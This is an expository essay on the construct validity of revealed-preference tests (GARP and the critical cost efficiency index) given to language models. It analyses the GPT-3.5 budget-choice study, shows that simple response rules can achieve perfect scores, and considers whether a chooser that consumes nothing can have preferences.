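# Construct validity of hypothetical economic choices made by language models

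## Budget choices, efficiency scores and construct validity

In a budget-choice task, the chooser has a fixed budget and decides how much to buy of two goods at stated prices. Economists have long used series of these tasks to measure how consistently people choose. Since 2023, researchers have also given them to large language models, which often choose more consistently than people do.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make budget choices similar to this one. The model has 100 points to spend, and one point buys either one unit of meat or two units of tomatoes. It might choose 50 units of meat and 100 of tomatoes. This choice is hypothetical, meaning that nobody delivers the stated outcome to anyone. A researcher can still collect answers at 25 sets of prices and compute an efficiency score between 0 and 1 from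 them, but it is much less clear what that score measures. It could reflect a preference of the model's own, rational-choice behaviour that the model learned from text, or the model's portrayal of how some person would answer.

### Revealed preference, from Samuelson to Afriat

The score comes from revealed preference theory, a branch of economics. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods (certain amounts of bread and cheese, for example) when she could have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the bundle she bought. His weak axiom of revealed preference requires that a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y never reveal a preference for y over x on another occasion.

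Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the later development of Samuelson's axiom. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it from pairs to chains of choices. Both he and Samuelson assumed that the economist can observe the whole demand function, which gives what the consumer would buy at every possible price and income, but nobody has such data. In 1967 Sydney Afriat started instead from a finite list of purchases, and Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP).

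To state the axiom exactly, let pₜ be the prices at the t-th choice and xₜ the bundle chosen. The cost of a bundle x at those prices is pₜ·x, the sum of each quantity times its price. Bundle xₜ is *directly revealed preferred* to bundle xₛ if pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning that the chooser took xₜ when xₛ cost no more. If xₛ cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the chooser could have bought xₛ plus something extra. Direct preferences link into chains, so if x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂, and x₂ to x₃, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₃.

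GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or through a chain, then xₜ must have cost at least as much as xₛ when the chooser took xₛ (pₛ·xₜ ≥ pₛ·xₛ). With only two goods, checking every pair of choices is enough, without following longer chains.

Anyone who maximises a utility function (a rule that gives each bundle a number, higher for better) will satisfy GARP, provided that more of something is always better. Afriat's contribution was the converse. His theorem states that three conditions are equivalent for any finite list of choices:

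1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers uₜ and λₜ, with every λₜ positive, such that uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of choices.
3. There is a continuous, monotone and concave utility function U such that each xₜ has the highest value of U among all the bundles the chooser could afford at choice t.

The inequalities in the middle condition connect the axiom to the utility function. In them, uₜ can be read as the utility of the bundle taken at choice t, and λₜ as the utility of one more unit of money at that point. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the gain in utility from moving from xₜ to xₛ is at most the slope at xₜ times the distance moved. At a bundle that maximises utility on a budget, the slope equals λₜ times the prices, which gives the inequality. Finding values of uₜ and λₜ that satisfy the inequalities is a routine linear programming problem,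 so a computer can run the test in moments.

The theorem concerns utility functions without flat regions, meaning that for every bundle, some nearby bundle is better. Without this requirement, a function that assigns every bundle the same utility would trivially explain any set of choices.

### The efficiency score

Take two choices between goods A and B, each on a budget of 10.

| Prices of A and B | Bundle taken | Its cost | Cost of the other bundle |
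|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 8 + 2 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

The chooser takes more of whichever good is more expensive. At the first prices it chooses (2, 4) although (4, 2) would have cost 2 units less, which implies that it strictly prefers (2, 4). At the second prices it chooses (4, 2) although (2, 4) would have cost 2 units less, which implies the opposite preference. The two choices therefore violate GARP. They also violate Afriat's inequalities, which require u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λs can satisfy.

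GARP either holds or fails, and a single mistake among 25 answers is enough to violate it. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how badly the data fail and is the efficiency score discussed throughout. Varian (1990) explains how to construct it in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*. The test multiplies every budget by the same number e, between 0 and 1, when comparing bundles, so xₜ counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if pₜ·xₛ ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. A smaller e removes more comparisons, and at e = 0 any data pass. The CCEI is the largest e at which no violation remains.

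In the example, each budget shrinks from 10 to 10e, and the bundle passed up costs 8. At e = 0.9 the budget is 9, which is still more than 8, so both strict preferences remain and contradict each other. At e = 0.8 the budget is exactly 8, and a chooser that is indifferent between the two bundles could have made both choices. Any e above 0.8 brings the contradiction back, so the score is 0.8. A chooser that always spends half its money on each good takes (5, 2.5) at the first prices and (2.5, 5) at the second. Each bundle would cost 12.5 at the other's prices, which exceeds the budget of 10, so the choices never conflict and the score is 1.

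Varian wrote that the efficiency index lets the consumer "waste" a fraction of income, which would be 20 per cent for a score of 0.8. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the shortfall from 1 as money that a subject leaves on the table. The worked example seems to support this reading, because the chooser would have spent 16 instead of 20, a saving of 20 per cent, if it had bought each bundle at the other set of prices.

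That match depends on symmetry, as Echenique (2021) shows in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* with an asymmetric pair of choices. At prices (1/2, 1) his consumer buys (0.4, 0.8), and at prices (1, 1/2) it buys (1, 0), spending 1 each time. The CCEI is again 0.8, but swapping the purchases would cut total spending from 2 to 1.3, a saving of 35 per cent. A deeper problem is that waste is relative to a goal that less money could have met, and the obvious goal, utility, is unavailable because no utility function fits choices that break GARP. Echenique recommends describing the score more carefully, in terms of cost efficiency, an interpretation that *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) also defends. A score of 0.8 means that some utility function exists for which, at every choice, 80 per cent of the budget could not have bought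 anything better than the chosen bundle. This is a weaker claim than "the chooser wasted a fifth of its money".

Ranking choosers by CCEI also needs care. In another of Echenique's examples, two consumers each switch between the same two sets of tastes. One switches in a single period out of ten and the other in every second period, but both score 0.8 because the score depended on the size of the contradiction and not on how often it occurred. A gap between a model's average score and the human average therefore does not directly show which is more rational, let alone by what percentage.

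Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the CCEI can equal 1, a perfect score, even though GARP fails, when a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. Suppose a chooser takes (2, 2) at prices (1, 1) and (3, 1) at prices (2, 1). The first choice reveals (2, 2) to be at least as good as (3, 1), since both cost 4. The second reveals (3, 1) to be strictly better, since it costs 7 and (2, 2) costs only 6. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is still 1 because any reduction in the budgets, however small, removes the first comparison. Small whole-number prices make such ties more likely. Andrews proves that ties have probability zero if the researcher draws prices at random from a continuous distribution and the chooser spends its whole budget on each question and answers each one independently of the others.

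Varian scored real consumers using purchases by 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital. The patients earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk while the experimenters doubled and halved prices over seven weeks. Twenty-nine patients satisfied GARP. Of the other nine, eight scored 0.91 or more and one scored 0.81. With only seven choices each, the patients had few chances to contradict themselves, so these scores probably overstate their consistency. But the patients consumed what they bought, so their choices had consequences for them.

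### From a score to a construct

Afriat's theorem proves that a utility function fits the choices, but not that anything inside the chooser uses one. For example, the half-and-half chooser can be a one-line program that spends half the budget on each good. Its choices satisfy GARP at all prices, and the function "quantity of A times quantity of B" fits them perfectly, yet the program doesn't rank bundles. It follows a response rule, which is a fixed procedure for answering. Many other utility functions also fit the same finite list of choices.

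Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty in training language models. He stresses that a model could pass every consistency test and still have terrible aims, because consistency does not restrict which objective explains the answers. A model trained successfully against this penalty would have a CCEI near 1 whether or not it preferred anything, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer preferences from the score.

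Defining preference as consistent choice would close the gap, but it would leave open the questions people care about, such as whether a model will pursue the same outcomes in another setting. It would also attribute preferences to the one-line program. Popular accounts of the field sometimes credit this definition to the young Samuelson, describing him as a behaviourist who wanted to free economics from the concept of utility. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, finds that picture misleading. By his account, Samuelson advocated ordinal utility from around mid-1938, an approach in which utility numbers record only the order of the options.

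Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, and the standard treatment is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" to mean an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score measures the attribute that researchers take it to measure. The issue arises whenever no single observable outcome can define that attribute.

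Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Using the scores to predict sweating needs no further defence unless somebody also claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, since it might instead measure something else, such as academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with ratings of tenseness by people who know the students, and barely correlate with career aims or social class, the evidence favours anxiety over ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of laws that tie a construct to observations and to other constructs its nomological network, and they hold that a construct with no such ties to observation does not belong in science.

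Arithmetic is enough to show that a model's 25 answers have a CCEI of 0.99, but not that the model has stable preferences. An efficiency score measures only internal consistency, and Cronbach and Meehl were wary of that kind of evidence. Agreement among the items of a test supports a construct only if the theory of that construct predicts agreement, and they warned that high internal consistency may even lower validity. The theory of preference does predict consistent choices, so a high score is some evidence of stable preferences, but the rival explanations of a language model's answers predict consistency too.

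*Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies to language models the kinds of validity that economists distinguish when they use surveys to value goods that no market sells. In this scheme, construct validity has two parts. Theoretical validity means that answers change as theory predicts, for example that choices don't violate GARP when prices change. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree. If a model's allocations imply that it ranks one bundle above another, it should also pick that bundle when a researcher offers the two side by side. Criterion validity is separate from construct validity and means that answers agree with some measure closer to the truth. Testing it in a budget task would mean comparing the stated allocation with what the chooser takes when it really receives the goods. Alexander and Kling left this test out of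 their own survey of six models because the model never pays.

### How a language model produces an answer

Rival interpretations of a language model's test score are based on how developers build the model and how researchers question it, whereas those of a human's score are based on what psychologists know about people.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and its text includes people discussing what they buy and like and, almost certainly, economics textbooks and worked answers to consumer-choice problems.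 In post-training, developers train the network further on example dialogues and ratings of its answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human judgements of the network's outputs as the training signal. Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with a recognisable manner. Many current models also learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them work through calculations.

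The researcher also controls the system prompt and the sampling temperature. The system prompt is a block of instructions that precedes the question. In the GPT-3.5 study, it cast the model as "a human decision maker" and told it to come up with the solutions that "you like most". This wording matters for interpretation because it invites the model both to portray a person and to report its own liking. The sampling temperature sets how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets nearly the same answer on every run. Higher settings let less probable tokens through. Researchers can therefore control part of the variation in a model's answers, which they cannot do with the day-to-day variation in people's answers.

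A model's twenty-five answers also may not come from a single chooser, as a person's do, because they may come from separate runs under whatever persona the prompt sets up. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role, since it is not clear that answers should agree across roles. This is sensible for measurement, but it implies that the consistency might be a property of the role rather than the model.

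### Three readings

The preference reading holds that the allocations express the model's own ranking of outcomes. On this view, training has given the network stable dispositions to favour some outcomes over others, and budget questions reveal these dispositions much as they would in a person. For this reading to hold, the ranking must also appear outside the task, though the model need not enjoy meat.

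According to the textbook reading, the allocations reproduce rational-choice behaviour, or the calculation behind it, that the model learned in training. A question with two goods, two prices and a budget looks like an exercise from an introductory economics course, and a model may solve it as one or use a simple default such as an even split. Alexander and Kling concede that their own tests are open to this explanation. A model could pass by applying a well-learned rule of thumb, and the results would not distinguish this from genuinely weighing the options.

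On the simulation reading, the model is portraying a human respondent, and any preferences in its answers belong to that character. Pretraining on human writing makes a model good at continuing a text as a particular kind of person would, and a prompt about a human decision maker specifies the person. The economist John Horton calls a language model in this role *homo silicus*, a simulated subject on whom researchers can try out experiments.

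These readings can be combined. A model might portray a respondent who solves the problem with the textbook method. Post-training might also turn a borrowed pattern into a disposition that the model shows everywhere. That disposition would not be any less the model's own merely because it came from other people's text, since human tastes have origins too. So for a given model and set of answers, the useful question is how much each reading explains.

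Econometricians would call this an identification problem, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from observationally equivalent alternatives. A high efficiency score alone cannot distinguish the three accounts, since all of them predict one, at least if the simulated respondent is careful. Their predictions differ under other conditions. If the model is simulating someone, its allocations should shift when the prompt describes a different person. If it is working from the textbook, its choices should become less consistent when the same problem looks nothing like an exercise. If the ranking is the model's own, it should stay the same under both changes and still guide what the model does when a choice has consequences.

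## What a high efficiency score rules out and what it leaves open

In a 2023 experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's efficiency scores were high enough to rule out random answering. But a very simple response rule would also produce scores that high, and the paper's preference estimates are close to those one such rule would produce.

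### The GPT-3.5 experiment

In each round, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT at the time, 100 points to divide between two goods at random exchange rates. One point bought between 0.1 and 1 unit of either good, and at least one of the two rates was 0.5 or higher. The researchers ran 25 rounds in a row and computed one efficiency score from all the answers.

The goods differed across four domains. In the risk domain they were two assets, each with a 50 per cent chance of being the only one to pay out. In the time domain they were money today and money a month later, in the social domain money for the decision maker and money for a stranger, and in the food domain meat and tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each domain 100 times at temperature 0, which gave 10,000 answers. They also asked the model comprehension questions, such as the return on a given investment,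 and it answered these correctly every time.

For comparison, 347 people from a representative US sample did the same tasks in July 2023. Each received $6, and one in 30 also received a bonus that depended on one of their decisions. For food, however, the bonus was a fixed $50 whatever the person chose, so the food choices were hypothetical for people as well.

GPT-3.5's mean efficiency score was between 0.997 and 0.999 in every domain, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. Between 81 and 95 of its 100 runs in each domain contained no GARP violation. The share of people without a violation ranged from roughly 43 per cent for food to 79 per cent for time. In earlier studies of people collected by Chen and colleagues, the mean scores averaged 0.918.

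High scores mean little if the budgets give a chooser few chances to contradict itself, as with the seven choices of Varian's hospital patients. Economists therefore estimate a test's power, the probability that it detects an inconsistent chooser. The usual method, which Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate choosers who pick a point uniformly at random on each budget line and count how many fail. With the budgets in this experiment, 99.9 per cent of the random choosers violated GARP, so GPT-3.5 was clearly not picking at random.

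The paper also reports how far each run's score exceeded the average score of random choosers facing the same budgets. The mean difference for GPT-3.5 was about 0.28, which puts the random choosers at about 0.72. The practical range is therefore 0.72 to 1, and people scored about nine-tenths of the way up it. The model's lead over people is statistically significant but small.

In a second power check, Chen and colleagues built 10,000 synthetic subjects, each by drawing 25 choices at random from all the real subjects' choices. At least 95 per cent of the synthetic subjects built from people's choices violated GARP, as expected when the choices of people with different tastes are combined. Only 8 to 26 per cent of those built from GPT-3.5's choices did. Choices from different runs were almost as consistent with each other as choices from the same run, so the 100 runs look more like one subject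 answering many times than like 100 subjects. Significance tests that treat each run as a separate subject therefore provide little evidence about how language models in general behave.

Chen and colleagues worried that the model might be clustering its answers at the ends of the budget line or in some other region, so they also tested whether it bought less of a good as the good became relatively more expensive. They measured this with the rank correlation between the ratio of quantities (x_A/x_B) and the ratio of prices (p_A/p_B). A value of −1 means that A's relative quantity fell whenever its relative price rose. GPT-3.5 averaged between −0.951 and −0.992 across the four domains, and people averaged between −0.673 and −0.826.

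### Restated prices and listed options

This result did not hold under two changes to the question format. The original questions gave prices as "1 point = X units". Chen and colleagues first rewrote them as "Y points = 1 unit", so that 0.8 units per point became 1.25 points per unit. In the second variation, they listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked for the best one. Neither change alters the prices, although the list omits the bundles between its 11 options.

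| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean efficiency score** | | | | |
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, restated prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| **Price-response correlation** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | −0.984 | −0.966 | −0.951 | −0.992 |
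| GPT-3.5, restated prices | −0.053 | −0.116 | 0.267 | −0.499 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 listed options | −0.589 | −0.497 | −0.519 | −0.533 |

The model did worst in the social domain with restated prices. Its mean score of 0.698 is slightly below the score of about 0.72 that random choosers achieve, and the positive correlation means that the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever payment had become more expensive.

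The same changes also made people less consistent, but the effect was much smaller. Averaged over the four domains, restating the prices lowered people's scores by 0.027 and GPT-3.5's by 0.154. The list of options lowered GPT-3.5's scores by 0.147 and people's by 0.009, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the pooled data, though the drops in the risk and time domains were significant. People outscored the model under both variations, so whether GPT-3.5 was "more rational than people" depended on which of two equivalent ways of writing a price the researchers used.

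The preference reading is partly defensible for the restated prices, where the model may have had a stable ranking of outcomes but made arithmetic errors. In its comprehension answers, it correctly calculated that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar yield 72 dollars, but it wrote out the division there, whereas the instructions for the real decisions asked for only the numbers of points. This defense is much weaker for the list, where each option stated the kilograms of meat and tomatoes, so the model had nothing to convert. A chooser with a ranking of bundles should find the list the easiest of the three formats, yet GPT-3.5's food score was lowest with it.

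Changing the wording of the price made the model's choices less consistent, but raising the temperature had little effect on consistency. The model failed to give a valid answer in 4.7 per cent of cases at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 per cent at a temperature of 1, though its remaining answers were about as consistent as before.

### Rules that never fail the test

A test has power only against a particular alternative. With the budgets in this experiment, the test detects 99.9 per cent of uniformly random choosers, but it has no power against a response rule that happens to coincide with maximising some utility function, however many budgets the researcher adds.

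Suppose a chooser has 100 points, and each point buys either 3 units of A or 1 unit of B. The table shows what they would choose under each of four rules.

| Response rule | Points on A and B | Bundle | Utility function that fits | Price-response correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the points on each good | 50 and 50 | 150 A, 50 B | A × B | −1 |
| Everything on the cheaper good | 100 and 0 | 300 A, 0 B | A + B | close to −1 |
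| Equal quantities of both goods | 25 and 75 | 75 A, 75 B | the smaller of A and B | none |
| Points in proportion to the exchange rates | 75 and 25 | 225 A, 25 B | √A + √B | −1 |

The first rule is the one-line half-and-half program from earlier. At every set of prices, each of the four rules selects a bundle that maximises the utility function listed beside it, so all four satisfy GARP and score exactly 1.

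The price-response check would catch only the rule of buying equal quantities, because the ratio of quantities never changes and so cannot correlate with prices. A chooser that always puts half its points on each good gets fewer units of whichever becomes more expensive, so its correlation is −1 without using the prices at all. Spending everything on the cheaper good also passes. The ratio is undefined when one quantity is zero, so Chen and colleagues adjusted such choices by 0.1 per cent of the budget, after which the correlation is strongly negative. The check does rule out some odd patterns of clustering, but passing it does not establish that a model responds sensibly to prices.

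For choices under risk, *Ever since Ellsberg* describes stricter versions of the efficiency score. They require choices to fit expected utility, or at least to respect first-order stochastic dominance, which means never taking a gamble when an equally affordable one offers better chances of every payoff. These versions can catch choosers whom the ordinary score misses. For example, someone who always puts 75 points on asset A has an ordinary score of 1. But when a point buys half a unit of A or one unit of B, they get 37.5 units of A and 25 of B. Since the assets are equally likely to pay, the reverse holding would offer the same gamble for 87.5 points. The dominance test penalises that waste, but it does not catch the four rules in the table, because each treats the two assets alike and never buys more of the more expensive one. The proportional split even fits expected utility exactly,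 for an investor whose utility is the square root of money.

### A proportional split

GPT-3.5's answers in the original format resemble the last rule in the table. Chen and colleagues do not make this comparison. It is an inference from their published numbers, and their raw data could show that it is wrong.

Let one point buy a units of good A or b units of good B. The prices in points are then p_A = 1/a and p_B = 1/b. A chooser who splits 100 points in proportion to the exchange rates puts 100a/(a + b) points on A. Each of those points buys a units, so the chooser gets 100a²/(a + b) units of A and, by the same reasoning, 100b²/(a + b) units of B. Dividing one by the other gives

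x_A/x_B = (a/b)² = (p_B/p_A)².

Now compare a chooser who maximises a utility function. For food and social choices, Chen and colleagues fitted the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form,

U = [α x_A^ρ + (1 − α) x_B^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where α is the weight on good A and ρ is a curvature parameter. A curvature of 1 means that the goods are perfect substitutes, and lower values mean that the chooser cares more about having some of both. The chooser does best where the ratio of marginal utilities equals the ratio of prices, which gives

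x_A/x_B = [(α/(1 − α)) × (p_B/p_A)]^(1/(1 − ρ)).

With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the first factor is 1 and the exponent is 2, so x_A/x_B = (p_B/p_A)², which is exactly the proportional split. In the example with rates of 3 and 1, both procedures give 225 units of A and 25 of B, a ratio of 3² = 9. The functions that Chen and colleagues used for risk and time imply the same formula, except that α has a different meaning.

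A model that simply split its points in proportion to the exchange rates would therefore produce an estimated weight of 0.5 and an estimated curvature of 0.5, whatever the goods were. These are the estimates from the pooled answers:

| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (α), GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| Weight (α), people | 0.618 | 0.513 | 0.735 | 0.583 |
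| Curvature (ρ), GPT-3.5 | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.520 | 0.491 |
| Curvature (ρ), people | 0.335 | 0.981 | 0.330 | 0.386 |

All eight of GPT-3.5's values are close to 0.5. Among the human values, only the weight for time (0.513) is that close, and the other seven range from 0.330 to 0.981. In the abstract of their published article, Chen and colleagues describe the model's parameters as "slightly different" from people's, which understates the difference. A curvature of 0.981 in the time domain means that people put nearly everything on whichever date paid better, which makes sense because money can be kept for a month. GPT-3.5 divided its points between the dates in about the same way as it divided them between meat and tomatoes.

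In the social domain, suppose that a point is worth 0.2 dollars to the decision maker and 0.8 dollars to the stranger. The human estimates imply keeping about 70 of the 100 points, while GPT-3.5's imply keeping about 20. GPT-3.5's estimates here match those for its choices involving tomatoes, which would be odd if they reflected generosity. A rule based only on the exchange rates explains the match without any further assumption.

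The proportional rule doesn't exactly describe every answer. The standard errors are only 0.002 to 0.004, so the curvature of 0.466 for time is about 11 standard errors from the rule's 0.5. In points, though, the discrepancy is small. With rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the rule puts 80 points on the first good, and the fitted functions imply 80 for risk, 78 for time, 83 for social and 79 for food. The paper's appendix also prints sample answers at these rates, from comprehension questions that asked the model to explain itself. Those answers put 75 points on the first good for time, 80 for social and 70 for food. A model that followed the rule loosely and preferred round numbers would produce answers like these.

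The same appendix contains an unintended test of the fitted utility functions. In the comprehension questions for the list format, Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose between two bundles, one with 40 units of one good and 10 of the other, and one with 72 and 2. The function √A + √B gives about 9.5 for the first bundle and 9.9 for the second, and the exact estimates for the time, social and food domains also rank the second higher. Yet the printed answer in all three domains is the first bundle, and the reason given in the social domain is "fairness and equality". The fitted ranking therefore fails the check of convergent validity in Alexander and Kling's scheme. Three examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the estimates describe how the model divided points and would not predict which of two bundles it would choose.

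For every run, the appendix plots A's share of the total quantity against the logarithm of the price ratio. Under the proportional-split account, this share is 1/(1 + (p_A/p_B)²), which equals 0.9 when A costs a third as much as B, 0.5 when the prices are equal and 0.2 when A costs twice as much. The account would be refuted if the points followed a clearly different curve, or if individual runs followed various other rules that merely averaged out to a curvature near 0.5. The second possibility is less likely because the estimated curvature varied little across runs, with standard deviations between 0.024 and 0.072, against 0.295 to 4.384 for people. The most direct check would be to compare each raw allocation with 100a/(a + b).

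Even with a perfect match, GPT-3.5 might really have ranked bundles by √A + √B and solved for the best one. An experiment could distinguish this from a rule based only on the exchange rates by giving the chooser some of one good for free. If the chooser in the example with rates of 3 and 1 already had 20 units of B, a maximiser of √A + √B would put 90 points on A instead of 75, since it would need to buy less B, while a chooser using only the exchange rates would still put 75.

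The restated prices are a rougher version of such an experiment. The ranking √A + √B implies the same bundles in both formats, but a chooser that mechanically applied the proportional split to the new numbers would pick different ones. For the rates of 3 and 1, it would see prices of 0.33 and 1, put 25 points on A and 75 on B, and get equal quantities, which would also earn a score of 1. GPT-3.5 did neither. It also didn't settle on an even split, the default that Chen and colleagues suspect, since a steady even split would have scored 1 with a correlation of −1. In the printed answers for 1.25 and 5 points per unit, it put 40, 80 and 100 points on the first good in the time, food and social domains, respectively. It looks as if the original wording cued a particular rule for splitting the points and the new wording did not.

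### Following a rule and having a preference

Economists have long known that orderly demand doesn't require a rational chooser. In a 1962 article quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, Gary Becker argued that downward-sloping demand comes from a general principle that also covers a wide range of irrational behaviour. On this view, the main evidence that households act "as if" they were rational is equally good evidence that they act "as if" they were irrational. Becker considered two kinds of irrational household. According to Peck (2004), one tries to repeat its past purchases and the other buys at random.

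If many households each pick a point uniformly at random on their budget line, on average they spend half their income on each good, just as a consumer maximising the utility function A × B would. A rise in the price of bread then lowers average purchases of bread, because half the income buys fewer loaves. Peck (2006) extends the argument to random choices with any distribution, where the average share is some other fraction but still buys less at a higher price. But no household is maximising anything, and in the simulations of Chen and colleagues 99.9 per cent of such random choosers violated GARP individually.

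Bronars's benchmark reuses Becker's random household. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces this history through six experiments that used the random chooser as the alternative to rational choice, and argues that the "as if" defence is weak and has harmed the design of such experiments. Budget tests on language models have the same problem. Comparing a model with a random chooser makes sense if random choice is the main alternative explanation to preference. That may be a reasonable assumption about a tired shopper, but for a language model the serious alternative is a systematic procedure, which no random benchmark can rule out.

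However, choosing by a procedure may be compatible with having preferences. A person who always splits a restaurant bill evenly is following a rule, and may also care about fairness. In *Identifying Rule-Based Rationality*, Halevy and Mayraz (2022) studied how people use rules to make choices. Their 324 participants, recruited from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and an Australian university, divided a budget among two, three or six equally likely securities in each of 30 problems. They did ten problems one at a time. For another ten, they designed a single investment rule and could see what it would buy in each problem. For the last ten, they chose which method to use.

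Two-thirds chose the rule. The proportion was about the same with two securities (68 per cent) as with six (70 per cent), though the share of people whose case-by-case choices satisfied GARP fell from 78 to 50 per cent. If people were using rules only to escape a hard calculation, more of them should have done so as the problems got harder. Halevy and Mayraz also found no sign that those who chose the rule were in a hurry. They conclude that many people have no detailed ranking of portfolios to consult, and that adopting a sensible rule is a reasonable way to decide without one.

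Halevy and Mayraz count two rules as equivalent to a simple utility function: spending everything on the cheapest security, and spending the same amount on each. Only 28 per cent of those who used a rule in the last part chose one of these. The share rises to about 45 per cent if it includes people who bought equal quantities of every security, which the same paper equates with infinite risk aversion. Either way, many people deliberately chose rules that no simple utility function describes.

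Some rules break GARP. One of their examples is to buy equal quantities of every security that costs at most twice as much as the cheapest. With a budget of 450 and prices of 6, 12 and 14, a chooser following this rule buys 25 units each of the first two. With the same budget and prices of 8, 9 and 16, it buys about 13.6 units of each security. The first bundle would have cost 425 at the second prices, and the second about 436 at the first prices. Both are under budget, so each choice reveals a strict preference for its bundle over the other. The efficiency score for this pair is about 0.97, which is typical of the people in the GPT-3.5 experiment. So a chooser can score below 1 while applying the same rule every time, and can score 1 without having any ranking.

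On this account, a rule differs from a ranking in how it carries over to new problems. Halevy and Mayraz imagine an investor who buys equal quantities of each security when prices are close together and only the cheapest when they are far apart. An economist who saw only the choices made at close prices would infer extreme risk aversion, while one who saw only the other choices would infer indifference to risk. Each economist's fitted utility function would be accurate for the data it was fitted to but useless for the other set.

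Their participants' rules were still connected to what they wanted. People designed each rule while looking at the portfolios it produced, and were more likely to keep it if it agreed with their case-by-case choices. Such a rule is one way of having a preference, because the person chose it for its results and could drop it if the results got worse. The same pattern of allocations would be much weaker evidence of a preference if the chooser applied the rule because of how the question looked. GPT-3.5's behaviour fits this second case better, since its pattern disappeared when the wording changed but the outcomes didn't. Researchers could run the three-part design on a language model to test whether it keeps a rule after being shown that the rule produces bundles it rejects when asked directly.

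### Tests on later models

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and researchers have since given budget tasks to stronger models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scored GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on sets of 25 decisions in two preference domains. GPT and DeepSeek outscored people, while Llama and Qwen may fall within the human range. All four scored significantly higher than 100 simulated random choosers. This extends the original result beyond one company's model, but because the benchmark was again random choice, it still doesn't rule out response rules as an explanation for the high scores.

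Andrews rightly notes that two goods and a limited number of budgets are a mild test, and that researchers could easily collect much richer data from language models than from people. Testing with more goods would make accidental consistency rarer and help detect choosers that follow no consistent rule. It would not detect the four rules above, which all extend to any number of goods and still score 1. Andrews also reports a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP, so even a single model's score can change with the role it is given.

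Studies of other kinds of choice have found similar results. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how several models trade off risk and return in investment portfolios and tested for properties such as transitivity. The models responded coherently to the economic content, much like textbook rational agents, but their choices also changed with economically irrelevant features. Rawat's survey likewise finds that revealed-preference results for language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. He adds that no study has yet run GARP tests directly on models trained with some of the newer alignment methods, so it is too early to say whether those models are still sensitive to wording.

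## Whether a chooser that consumes nothing can express a preference

GPT-3.5's allocations looked more like the output of a splitting rule than a ranking of foods. A better model might give answers that no simple rule reproduces and that stay the same however the questions are worded. Some people would still deny that the model preferred tomatoes to meat, because it never gets either.

### The argument from non-consumption

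The objection starts from two premises:

1. A choice reveals a preference only if the chooser cares which outcome occurs.
2. The model gets no outcome, since nobody gives it any food.

The conclusion that the model's answer reveals no preference doesn't follow yet, because a chooser might care about an outcome without getting anything from it. The argument also needs the premise that a chooser cares about an outcome only if it receives or consumes something as a result.

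People can have preferences about things they will never consume. A man who leaves half his estate to his daughter and half to a hospital will be dead when they receive the money. People donate to protect snow leopards they will never see. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, gives the example of Abigail, who wants the Republicans to regain a majority in the US Senate and rightly believes that the result won't affect her own interests.

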